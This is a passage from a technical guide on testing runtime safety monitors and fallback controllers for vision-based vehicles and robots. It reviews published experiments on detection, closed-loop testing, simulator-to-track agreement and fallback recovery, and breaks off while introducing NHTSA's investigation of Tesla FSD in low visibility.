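Scored by the first method, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rarely raised a false alarm. But it prevented only half of the collisions and reduced availability by 80%. After an alarm, the car stayed stopped until the end of the run, so it could lose many seconds of driving to a single false alarm.

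In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from a picture of the ground, and a monitor rejected sites that appeared to contain roads or buildings. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when scored by the unsafe sites it rejected, but only 0.108 when scored by the safety of the place where the drone would land. The second score was negative for some pictures because the monitor had rejected a good site, which left the drone with a worse one or forced it to open its parachute and come down wherever it was.

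## Running the whole system under disturbance

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing one degree away from its lane drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second, so it is 1.5 metres off centre after a little over four seconds. A test on stored pictures cannot reproduce this drift, because the pictures usually come from a person driving in the middle of the lane.

The usual score for steering networks also hides such errors. It is the mean absolute error,

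MAE = (|θ₁ − p₁| + … + |θₙ − pₙ|) / n

where θ is the right steering angle for each picture and p is the network's prediction. A network that steers one degree too far left and one degree too far right by turns has an MAE of 1 degree, and so does a network that always steers one degree too far left. On the road, the alternating errors mostly cancel out. The constant error pushes the car towards the edge, unless the changed view makes the network steer back.

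### Small errors that matter and large ones that do not

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They extended an earlier comparison, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), from two public steering networks to three. They generated random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, by varying 32 properties such as the road's shape, the weather and the car's speed. For the offline test, they calculated each network's mean absolute error on pictures from a car that followed the road correctly. For the online test, they let the network steer and counted a violation if the car strayed 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane. The study covered more than 700 scenarios and took about 350 hours of simulation.

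Large prediction errors on the stored pictures always led to serious violations when the network steered. But many other violations occurred because small prediction errors accumulated. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as particular roads or weather, in which the stored-data test would reliably predict the result of the closed-loop test. They found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%. A stored-data test can therefore reject a bad steering network early, but a network that passes it still needs a closed-loop test.

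Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, found that the size of a network's error did not reliably indicate whether the whole system would fail. They simulated a Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline using images from a wing camera, and a simple controller steers it back towards the line. From some starting positions the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a large TaxiNet error, while from others it ran off even though the error was small. Changing the error threshold for counting a failure did not remove the mismatch.

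The two studies seem to contradict each other about large errors because Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over a whole drive, while Gupta and colleagues looked at single pictures. A large average error means that the network keeps steering wrongly, but a network can correct a single large error using the next few pictures.

### Choosing where the disturbance enters

A closed-loop test starts with a choice of entry point, which determines the parts of the system that the disturbance can affect.

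| Entry point | Example | Parts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Fog in the simulator, a covered lane marking on a track | All sensors, the network and the monitor |
| Sensor | A turned camera, fewer electrons per pixel | Everything that uses this sensor |
| Network input | A blur filter on the finished picture | The network, and the monitor if it uses the same picture |
| Hardware | Flipped bits, late results, a weak motor | Whatever depends on the faulty part |

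Adding a disturbance at the wrong point in the system can make a monitor or backup look much better or worse than it is. If the tester blurs the picture on its way to the network but the monitor reads the camera directly, the monitor has no blur to detect. If the tester adds fog only to the camera's pictures, a backup laser sensor will work normally, although real fog would weaken its beam too.

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) introduced disturbances at several points in a small rover that follows a road marked with coloured tape. They applied 13 filters, including noise, blur and fog, to the pictures before they reached the network. They also changed the scene by covering the tape, shining a torch or placing obstacles, and they trained faulty networks, for example by giving 15% or 20% of the training pictures random steering angles. They had to leave out six other filters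 that were too slow to run while the rover was moving. A slow filter would also have delayed the pictures, adding a second disturbance to the test.

Ayerdi and colleagues switched each filter on after 20 seconds of normal driving. This is good practice because the tester knows exactly when the disturbance began and can count any earlier alarm as false. The location of the disturbance also matters. The torch and the obstacles affected the rover so differently on bends and straight stretches that the researchers recorded bends and straight stretches separately.

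### Running every scenario twice

The tester runs each disturbed scenario twice, once with the monitor connected to the fallback and once with it disconnected. Both runs start from the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. A pedestrian, for example, steps out at the same moment in both runs, so any difference in the outcome should come from the monitor and fallback.

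Once the fallback has started, the car is in a different place in each run, and the two runs diverge. If the simulator takes all its random numbers from a single list, one extra draw changes every later event, including those that have nothing to do with the car. Giving traffic, weather and sensor noise separate seeds largely prevents this.

In the run without the monitor's protection, it is best to leave the monitor on and disconnect only its link to the fallback. The computer then has the same workload in both runs, and the tester can see when the alarm sounds and what happens if the fallback doesn't respond.

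Runs with the same seed may still differ. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated several simulations five times with identical settings, and the car took a somewhat different path each time. The simulator was deterministic, so they attribute the differences to the driving software or its connection to the simulator. To measure this effect, the tester should run some scenarios twice without the monitor and count how often the outcomes differ.

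### Deciding what counts as harm

The definition of failure should come from the hazard analysis and describe what happens to the vehicle or robot. For example, Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers turn the aim of not hitting a person into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and its distance to the nearest obstacle.

A measurement on a continuous scale is more useful than a yes or no. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, use

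y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres

for a taxiing aircraft, so that a run fails if y ever reaches zero. A run whose highest value is −0.1 was nearly a failure, while one that never rises above −4 was comfortably safe.

How distance is measured can change whether a test passes or fails. Fremont and colleagues required at least 2.5 metres between the centre of a car and the centre of a pedestrian. The car's front is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so the pedestrian's centre had to be at least 0.4 metres from the front bumper but 1.55 metres from the door. Some violations at the side were therefore not even near-collisions. The researchers planned to measure from the car's surface in future.

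The definition of failure must also cover harm caused by the fallback. If only leaving the lane counts as failure, a car that stops abruptly in fast traffic will pass the test.

### Putting everything on one clock

For each run, the tester records when the disturbance began, when the network's error exceeded its limit, when the alarm sounded, when the fallback took effect and when any harm occurred. These times all have to come from the same clock, because a small offset between two logs could make a late alarm look early.

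Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Fog begins at 20.0 seconds. The network's error exceeds its limit at 21.2 seconds, the alarm sounds at 22.0 and the brakes take effect at 22.4. In the paired run without the monitor, the car leaves the road at 24.5 seconds. To stop in time, a car with speed v and deceleration a must start braking at least v/2a before it would have left the road, which is 1.1 seconds here. The car must therefore start braking by 23.4 seconds. This gives a lead time of 1.4 seconds after the alarm, although the alarm sounds 2.5 seconds before the accident.

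The monitor's calculations also take time. If the simulator pauses while the monitor works, a slow monitor will appear to respond instantly. The tester should therefore measure the delay on the computer the vehicle will carry and add it to the simulation.

### Sorting the pairs

Comparing the two runs of each pair gives the following results.

| Without the monitor | With the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
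| Harm | No harm, fallback started | Harm avoided |
| Harm | Harm | Harm missed |
| No harm | No harm, fallback started | Needless intervention |
| No harm | Harm, fallback started | Harm caused by the fallback |
| No harm | No harm, no fallback | Normal operation |

If the outcomes differ even though the fallback never started, the difference is due to chance, and the tester should not credit or blame the monitor for it. Cases of missed harm need further sorting by timing, because a missing alarm, a late alarm and a failed fallback need different repairs. Even when an intervention was needless, the monitor may have correctly detected a network error that happened to be harmless.

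Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs without a monitor end in harm. With the monitor, the system avoids harm in 60 of these and misses it in 40. It also intervenes needlessly in 90 other runs and causes harm in eight of them. The number of harmful runs falls from 100 to 48, a safety gain of 0.052 if the tester scores each run by its outcome. Comparing only the totals would hide the eight accidents that followed needless interventions. But if the tester repeats the 1,000 runs without a monitor, and about eight that were safe the first time end in harm the second time, the fallback may have caused none of those accidents.

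### Steering monitors in a simulator and on a rover

The best-known experiments with driving monitors cover only half of this procedure. Researchers recorded drives that ended in failure and checked whether a monitor would have raised an alarm beforehand, but they did not connect the monitor to a fallback.

One of these monitors, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress ordinary driving pictures and reconstruct them. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, the picture is probably unlike the training pictures. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that examines the steering network instead. The monitor maps how much a small change to each pixel would alter the steering angle, averaged over 20 slightly noisy copies of the picture. One of its two best versions raises an alarm if the map changes too much from one picture to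 the next.

Stocco and colleagues tested both monitors in the Udacity driving simulator with DAVE-2, a small network that steers from camera pictures. They recorded 71 laps, 51 in bad weather or darkness and 20 with a faulty network. The car left the road 349 times. The table shows the share of these failures preceded by an alarm in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds beforehand. SelfOracle originally used the average score in the window, and the researchers also tried the highest score.

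| Monitor | Disturbance | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ThirdEye | Milder weather | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| ThirdEye | Faulty network | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| SelfOracle, average score | Severe weather or darkness | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| SelfOracle, average score | Milder weather | 100% | 92% | 72% |
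| SelfOracle, average score | Faulty network | 59% | 9% | 3% |
| SelfOracle, highest score | Faulty network | 97% | 70% | 54% |

SelfOracle's alarms probably came so late in those laps because it examines only the pictures, and a faulty network does not change these until the car begins to stray. The simulated car drove at 30 miles per hour, so with the braking assumed above, an alarm one second before the failure would be slightly too late. Only the figures for two and three seconds are for alarms that could have helped.

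Stocco and colleagues set the thresholds to allow alarms in 5% of windows during normal driving. With one-second windows, that averages one false alarm every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, so a car that stopped at each one would be unusable.

ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle may also be smaller than reported. Stocco and colleagues combine precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of failures detected) into

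F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

which gives recall more weight. For SelfOracle with the highest score in severe weather or darkness, they report an average F₃ of 33%, with an average precision of 23% and a recall of 87%. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 68%. Averaging over different conditions could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. With 68%, ThirdEye's lead in the overall average would be about 16 percentage points instead of 28. The researchers also chose ThirdEye's best versions using the same failures on which they compared it with SelfOracle.

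Ayerdi and colleagues' monitor, MarMot, needs only one extra run of the steering network per picture. It applies a small change whose effect on the right answer is known. The most successful version on the rover mirrors the picture, which should reverse the steering angle. If the network answers s for the original and m for the mirrored picture, the score is

u = |s + m|

If the network steers +10 degrees for a picture and −9 degrees for its mirror image, the picture scores 1; if it steers +4 degrees for the mirror image, the picture scores 14. MarMot combines the scores of the last ten pictures to avoid reacting to a single odd one. The check would miss a network that always steered straight ahead, because every picture would score zero, the best possible result.

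Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on their rover and on recordings from the DAVE-2 simulations. The table gives the share of failures detected, with separate figures for the rover's two circuits. "Ensemble" is a monitor that compares the outputs of ten separately trained steering networks.

| Monitor | Rover, filters | Rover, changed scene | Rover, faulty network | Simulated car, weather or darkness | Simulated car, faulty network |
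|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored picture | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% | 54% | 43% |
| SelfOracle | 9%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Ensemble | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% | 26% | 22% |

SelfOracle was the best of the three monitors in the simulator but the worst on the rover, so a tester relying on the simulated results would have chosen the wrong monitor for the rover. Its AUROC for external disturbances fell from 0.90 in the simulator to between 0.26 and 0.52 on the rover. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold does not explain the drop. The simulator's limited realism may not explain it either, because the two tests also used different vehicles, steering networks and disturbances.

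MarMot's perfect score on the rover's faulty networks calls for some caution, because an alarm at any time in a recording counted as a detection, and these networks drove for an average of 40 seconds on one circuit and 20 on the other before they failed. After a filter or a change to the scene, the monitors had only about seven and five seconds. The mirrored-picture check raised no false alarms in normal laps on the first circuit, but raised them in about a tenth of normal laps on the second. The results for changed scenes come from only nine recordings per circuit, so the 44% is four detections.

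DAVE-2 is also much simpler than the models in newer cars and robots, so these detection rates may not apply to them. In the 2026 experiments described above under ageing, Jadhav and colleagues tested a monitor on a vision-language-action model, but they too scored its alarms and not the result of a fallback.

### A monitor trained on the system's failures

Gupta and colleagues did connect their monitor to a fallback. They also trained it to recognise pictures that lead to accidents, whether or not TaxiNet's error is large. This requires knowing which starting positions end with the aircraft off the runway. For a starting state x, made up of the aircraft's position and heading, they calculate

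V(x) = the smallest distance to the runway's edge during the next 8 seconds

with distances beyond the edge counted as negative. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft runs off, so x is a failing state.

Simulating a separate drive from every state would take too long, so the researchers divided the possible states into a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points, or about a million. At each point, the X-Plane flight simulator drew the picture the camera would take, and TaxiNet and the controller turned it into a steering command. A numerical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, then worked backwards from the runway's edge to find every state that leads there. The researchers repeated this for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover, which required about 12 million pictures. The method suits this problem because only three numbers describe the aircraft's state. With six, an equally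 fine grid would have about a trillion points.

They then took 20,000 random states in each of the 12 conditions, labelled the picture from each state as safe or failing, and trained an image classifier on the pictures. In tests at a new time of day and at two new airports, the classifier recognised 90% to 97% of the pictures that led to failure and classified 90% to 98% of all pictures correctly. It had learned that a picture taken close to the runway's edge is dangerous by day but may be safe at night, when the edge lights help TaxiNet. It made most of its mistakes near the boundary between safe and failing states, where almost identical pictures can have different outcomes. It also did poorly on yellow runway lines, which were absent from its training pictures.

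The fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every rejected picture. Gupta and colleagues report its effect for only one case, in which the share of failing states fell from 28.2% to 16.9%. The monitor recognised more than nine tenths of the dangerous pictures, but the fallback prevented only about two fifths of the failures. Some of those failures may only have been postponed, since a slower aircraft could leave the runway after the 8 seconds. The two percentages are totals, so they would not show whether the fallback caused failures in states that were otherwise safe. They also do not estimate how often a real aircraft would fail, because they are shares of a grid that gives a position at the runway's edge as much weight as one on the centreline.

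Sharifi and colleagues predict failures from the recent past, which might help with pictures that look alike. Their monitor takes the network's latest answers, the recent values of y and conditions such as cloud cover, and forecasts a range for y over the next few moments. It raises an alarm if the pessimistic end of that range reaches zero. It does not need access to the network's internals, which suits companies that buy the network from a supplier. In tests with a taxiing aircraft and a simulated car, the forecasts were most accurate when they covered only the minimum reaction time. A forecast that short leaves no margin if the fallback takes longer than expected.

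### How often the track agrees with the simulator

Results from a simulator depend on how well it imitates reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. One that is too easy hides failures and gives false confidence, while one with unrealistic flaws wastes engineers' time on failures that would never occur on the road.

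Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated tests on a real track. They built a detailed copy of a test site in California and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated. In 1,294 simulations they varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2% of the simulations broke the 2.5-metre rule. The researchers chose seven cases and ran them 23 times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

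| Result in the simulator | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator and the track therefore agreed in 5 of 8 runs of the cases the simulator predicted to be unsafe, and in 14 of 15 runs of those it predicted to be safe. Agreement on the safe cases was high partly because 17 of the 23 track runs were safe overall. The difference in unsafe runs is more informative, at 63% when the simulator predicted danger and 7% when it did not. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests. But with so few runs, the true rate of agreement for the predicted unsafe cases could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, even if the runs were independent.

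Results varied widely from run to run. In one case that was safe in the simulator, where the smallest distance was 5.85 metres, the real car once came within 1.94 metres of the dummy's centre. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. One track run is therefore not enough to confirm or refute a simulated result. Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The researchers then simulated four of the track runs again, using the timings recorded on the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations differed from one another by only about 1 to 4.

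The causes of the failures limit what this experiment can show about neural networks. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to the car's planning software, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking. They attributed another to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and the last, the only collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The agreement between simulator and track therefore mostly concerns decisions, and gives little evidence about whether simulated sensor data cause the same perception errors as real data.

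Ul Haq and colleagues compared perception errors by matching 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that had similar steering angles. They counted the results as consistent if a network's MAE differed by no more than 2.5 degrees between the two. Two networks met this limit in about 96% of the pairs and the third in 66%, and the researchers concluded that simulated pictures are a reliable substitute for real ones. The limit seems too generous, because the networks' MAE on the full set of real test pictures was only 0.9 to 1.4 degrees. The average difference between simulated and real results was 0.6 to 2.0 degrees, often about as large as the error being measured.

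There is little evidence about which simulator flaws matter most. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even those studies do not establish which differences change a test's result. More realistic images are therefore not in themselves a reason to trust the result of a simulated test.

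### Dividing the work between simulator, hardware and track

A simulator is useful for finding possible failures and for comparing two versions of a system in thousands of paired runs. Both runs in a pair share the simulator's flaws, which often cancel out in the comparison. They do not cancel out if they affect the monitor, for example by making artificial fog easier for it to recognise than real fog. Absolute failure rates from a simulator need checking against real data before anyone relies on them.

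Testing for timing problems and computing faults requires the vehicle's real computer. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, this computer receives simulated pictures and sends its commands back to the simulator. The tester can check whether the monitor finishes in time when the computer is busy or hot, and whether a flipped bit disables the monitor. The camera is usually still simulated, so the test does not cover its lens or electronics.

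Braking distances, tyre grip and the behaviour of real sensors in fog have to be measured on a track. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests make some of this safer by having a real car drive on an empty track and react to virtual pedestrians. These tests use the car's real brakes but simulate its view of the pedestrians. Small vehicles such as Ayerdi and colleagues' rover are cheap and have real cameras and motors, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that results from them do not automatically apply to full-size cars. They suggest recording, for every test, whether the scenario, the other road users, the sensing, the positioning, the vehicle's movement and the control computer were real or simulated.

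Track time is scarce. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and another half day for about 25 runs. Track tests should include some cases in which the monitor prevented harm in simulation, because the claim that it makes the system safer depends on them. They should also include cases in which the fallback caused harm in simulation, and cases that were only just safe. Each case needs several runs, both with the monitor and, where a dummy or an empty run-off area makes it safe, without it.

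## Testing the fallback itself

In a test of the whole system, the fallback runs only when the monitor raises an alarm. If 1,000 runs produce 60 alarms, the tester sees the fallback run only 60 times, and only in situations that triggered this monitor. The tester should therefore also replace the monitor with a switch, which can start the fallback in any situation and as often as necessary. The fallback needs its own tests because it can perform much worse than the monitor, as it did in Gupta and colleagues' taxiing aircraft.

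### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Working brakes, enough distance, a safe place to stand | A motorway lane with fast traffic behind |
| Slowing down | An early start, and a network that copes better at low speed | Thick fog that the car has already entered |
| Simpler controller | Reliable measurements, and a situation it can still handle | A robot that has already tipped too far |
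| Second model | Right answers where the first model is wrong | Fog that blinds the camera both models use |
| Person | Time, attention, and enough information to act | A driver who is asleep or looking away |

A car needs little more than its brakes to stop in its lane. Pulling over is usually safer, but to find the hard shoulder the car may need the same network that the monitor has just rejected. Some machines cannot simply stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over.

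Systems that fall back on a simpler controller often follow the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified one that takes over when safety is threatened. The second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically, but their proof depends on assumptions, for example about tyre grip or the accuracy of the speed reading. The tester has to check whether these assumptions still hold when the second controller takes over.

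### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Suppose R is the set of situations from which the fallback can reach a safe state without causing harm. The system has to switch early enough that it will still be inside R when the fallback takes effect. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, this means

d ≥ vτ + v²/2a

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the braking deceleration and τ the delay between the obstacle's coming into view and the brakes' taking effect. The same network error can therefore call for an immediate switch at 80 metres and leave some time at 200.

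The rule is this short because only two numbers describe the car's situation. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, studied the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose state takes 69 numbers to describe. Its fallback is a controller that tries to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. Nobody can write down R for such a machine, so they trained a network to estimate

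V(x) = average of (smallest value of g during the next 3 seconds)

when the fallback takes over in state x. Here g is zero or less when the robot stands upright and still, and approaches 1 as it gets further from that condition. The average covers random differences in floor friction, body mass and sensor noise.

The robot switches to the balancing controller when V rises above −0.2, which leaves a margin below zero. It also switches when the estimated uncertainty in the network's value for V exceeds 0.2, because the network might underestimate V in states unlike any in its training. Neither condition depends on whether the walking controller has made an error. A robot that is walking badly may continue as long as the balancing controller could save it, and a hard push can trigger the fallback even if the walking controller is working perfectly.

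### A time budget for a car

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 30²/12 = 75 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view at 120 metres, the car has 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before it must be braking fully. The system might spend 0.8 seconds on detection, 0.3 on the decision and 0.4 on building up brake pressure. That would use all 1.5 seconds, and the car would stop just as it reached the obstacle.

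If the driver needs 2.5 seconds, the car travels 75 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the obstacle at about 19 metres per second. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop, so the brakes must take effect within 0.25 seconds instead of 1.5.

In fog that limits visibility to 60 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second could not stop in time even if it braked without delay. Solving the inequality for v gives the highest safe speed.

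| Obstacle visible at | Highest safe speed, 1.5 s delay | Highest safe speed, 2.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 30.0 m/s | 25.8 m/s |
| 60 m | 19.3 m/s | 15.7 m/s |
| 30 m | 12.0 m/s | 9.2 m/s |

The car must already have slowed to this speed when the obstacle appears. Slowing from 30 to 19 metres per second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about 130 metres. A monitor that reacts only when the camera can barely see therefore triggers this fallback too late.

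The tester should fill in the budget with delays measured on the vehicle's own computer and brakes. Slow cases matter more than average ones. If the average delay is 1.5 seconds and half of all runs take longer, up to half of the stops from 120 metres will fail.

### Five tests

The tester should begin by forcing the switch to the fallback from bad starting states. For a car, these combine high speeds, short distances, bends, poor grip and a steering wheel that is already turned. The tester can repeat the switch from each combination, map where the fallback succeeds, and compare this area with the switching rule.

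To produce bad states, Feng and colleagues pushed their simulated walking robot for one second with a force of 100 newtons on the pelvis, torso or foot. They did not place it directly in an awkward pose because a small error can make its foot overlap the floor, and the simulator then calculates impossible forces. They recorded the robot's state when the push ended, sorted the states by difficulty, and simulated the balancing controller 100 times from each.

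This also tested how well the monitor could identify states from which the fallback could recover. At first, it identified only 43% of the recoverable states in the hardest group, but this rose to 87% after 30 rounds of training on new states found by an automated search. Missing a recoverable state merely starts the fallback too soon. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and about 6% of the pushed states that the trained monitor classed as recoverable were not.

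Another test is to start the fallback when nothing is wrong, as every false alarm in service will do. This is done both at random moments and at awkward ones, such as while overtaking or on a railway crossing. If the monitor raises a false alarm every 10 hours and one needless start in 1,000 causes harm, the fallback will cause harm about once every 10,000 hours.

The tester should also disturb the fallback's own sensors, for example by freezing the speed reading, blurring the backup camera or delaying its pictures, and then force the switch to the fallback. Estimated quantities need the same tests. On the real G1 robot, a small neural network estimates height and body velocity from internal sensors, and an error in those estimates could make the monitor's assessment of what the fallback can do wrong.

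The tester can make the system switch back and forth by keeping a disturbance close to the alarm threshold. If a car slows down whenever visibility falls below 60 metres, patches of fog with visibility between 55 and 65 metres may make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. A common remedy is to require clearly better conditions, such as 80 metres of visibility, before switching back. Feng and colleagues' robot keeps balancing until it stands still before switching back. The tester should count the switches and look for sudden movements at each one, since a controller that has been idle may start from outdated values.

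When the fallback is a person, the tests must include inattentive people. A volunteer who expects an alarm will react faster than a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour. The test can put drivers in a simulator for a long, uneventful drive, with a phone within reach, and sound an alarm at an unannounced time. It should measure how long the driver takes to brake or steer effectively, because touching the wheel does not avoid an obstacle. Some drivers will not respond at all, so the test should run long enough to show how the system handles that.

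### Every fall predicted, few prevented

Feng and colleagues then connected their monitor to the balancing controller and pushed the simulated robot at random while it walked. They tested a healthy walking controller and one degraded by severe sensor noise and signal losses, and did 4,096 runs for each maximum push length.

| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs in which the fallback started |
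|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.15 s | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

In the tests with the healthy controller, the monitor predicted every fall in advance, so a score for detection alone would have been perfect. But under the longest pushes, the fallback reduced the number of falls only from about 500 to 366. It started in about 827 runs, and roughly 44% of those ended in a fall.

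Feng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining falls to the large random variations in their simulation, and expect a real robot to fall less often. This is plausible, but their only evidence is a demonstration on the real robot, for which they report no failure rates.

Under the most severe pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure (V of at least 0.9). By the time of that prediction, the balancing controller can probably no longer prevent the fall, so the remaining time is for a further fallback that softens it, for instance by bending the knees. Some falls left less time than the average.

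The degraded controller benefited much more, but the fallback interrupted nearly every run. Feng and colleagues describe the noise and signal losses as faults of the walking controller. If the balancing controller had clean readings, the results may not apply to a robot whose sensor failures affect both controllers.

### How far ahead the monitor looks

Tsai and Hariri tested commands that are safe when given but prevent a car from completing its mission. On a simulated highway, they injected faults that made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or fall too far behind to finish within its remaining budget. Their monitor predicts the car's next few steps and rejects a command if any of them would break a driving-safety rule or make the mission impossible to complete. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

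In 108 runs with faults, the share of completed missions rose from about 44% without a monitor to 73% with the monitor. The share stayed at 44% with a Simplex design that checked only driving safety, and with a monitor that checked only whether the current state broke a mission rule, although that monitor detected 41% of the faults and started the fallback about 30 times per run. These runs used a rule-based planner. In a smaller test of 36 runs, where a neural network gave the commands, the share rose from 28% to 75%.

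Changing the number of predicted steps gave a surprising result.

| Steps ahead | Future faults detected | Missions completed | Fallback starts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 94% | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 75% | 73% | 5.5 |

Of the four monitors, the one with the best detection rate had the fewest completed missions. Tsai and Hariri explain that with short predictions, the monitor reacts too late for the fallback to rescue the mission.

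Looking further ahead can also cause needless rejections. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of acceptable commands when it looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. The completion rates in these runs are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six runs per setting, which is too few to explain the drop at eight steps.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 failed runs. The fallback had started in all of them, and 24 involved a failure of ordinary driving safety. They conclude that the fallback was too weak and that detection was mostly adequate. However, detection was late or absent in nine of the 30 runs, so a stronger fallback might not have prevented those failures. Dense traffic was a factor in 21 runs. Slowing down in dense traffic can itself be dangerous, and paired runs with the fallback disconnected would show whether the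 fallback caused any of the failures.

### Recovery that is only apparent

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) reports an even wider gap between detection and recovery. The system in its experiment answers questions by searching for passages of text in 30 steps. It is a hybrid because it combines learned components with an explicit model of how its internal state should develop. From the fifth step on, the search tool received a query from a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant text.

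The monitor calculates how far each passage departs from what the system expected:

ν = 1 − cos(expected passage, retrieved passage)

A list of numbers represents the meaning of each passage, and ν is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The monitor squares and scales ν, averages the result over three steps, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold set in undisturbed runs. The system then changes how it uses the search tool, gives new text less influence, and moves its internal state back towards an earlier one. The system counts as recovered when the average falls to 85% of the threshold.

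The monitor detected instability in 79% of 120 runs, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began. The system recovered in only about three of those runs (3%). Next, Or removed the recovery measures one at a time.

| Version | Instability detected | Recovered, of those detected |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 79% | 3% |
| Without the return to an earlier state | 100% | 11% |
| Without reduced influence of new text | 100% | 19% |
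| Without the change in tool use | 78% | 0% |

Changing how the system used the tool was necessary because adjusting its internal state could not correct the wrong queries. The other two measures seem to have made recovery rarer. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which attributes more frequent recoveries to the return to an earlier state.

The definition of recovery makes the comparison uncertain, however, because the average also falls if the system gets used to the irrelevant text. A version with no recovery measures got used to the text in this way, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 7% of its runs even though the system had drifted far from the original question. Some of the recoveries in the 19% may have happened this way. Testers should therefore check whether the system has returned to its proper task, since the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of recovery.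 According to Or, the system is a testbed that nobody had optimised for answering questions, so the 3% can't be taken as an estimate for other systems.

### Tesla's warning about its own cameras

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras. Its fallback is the driver, who must watch the road and take over when necessary. A monitor, called the "degradation detection system", is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

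Tesla introduced it in 2021, when the company began phasing out radar. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, justified the change by saying that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that people also drive with eyes and a brain. Jalopnik objects that radar works in many conditions that blind a camera.

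In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of how well FSD detects reduced visibility and responds to it. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to the next stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002) that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

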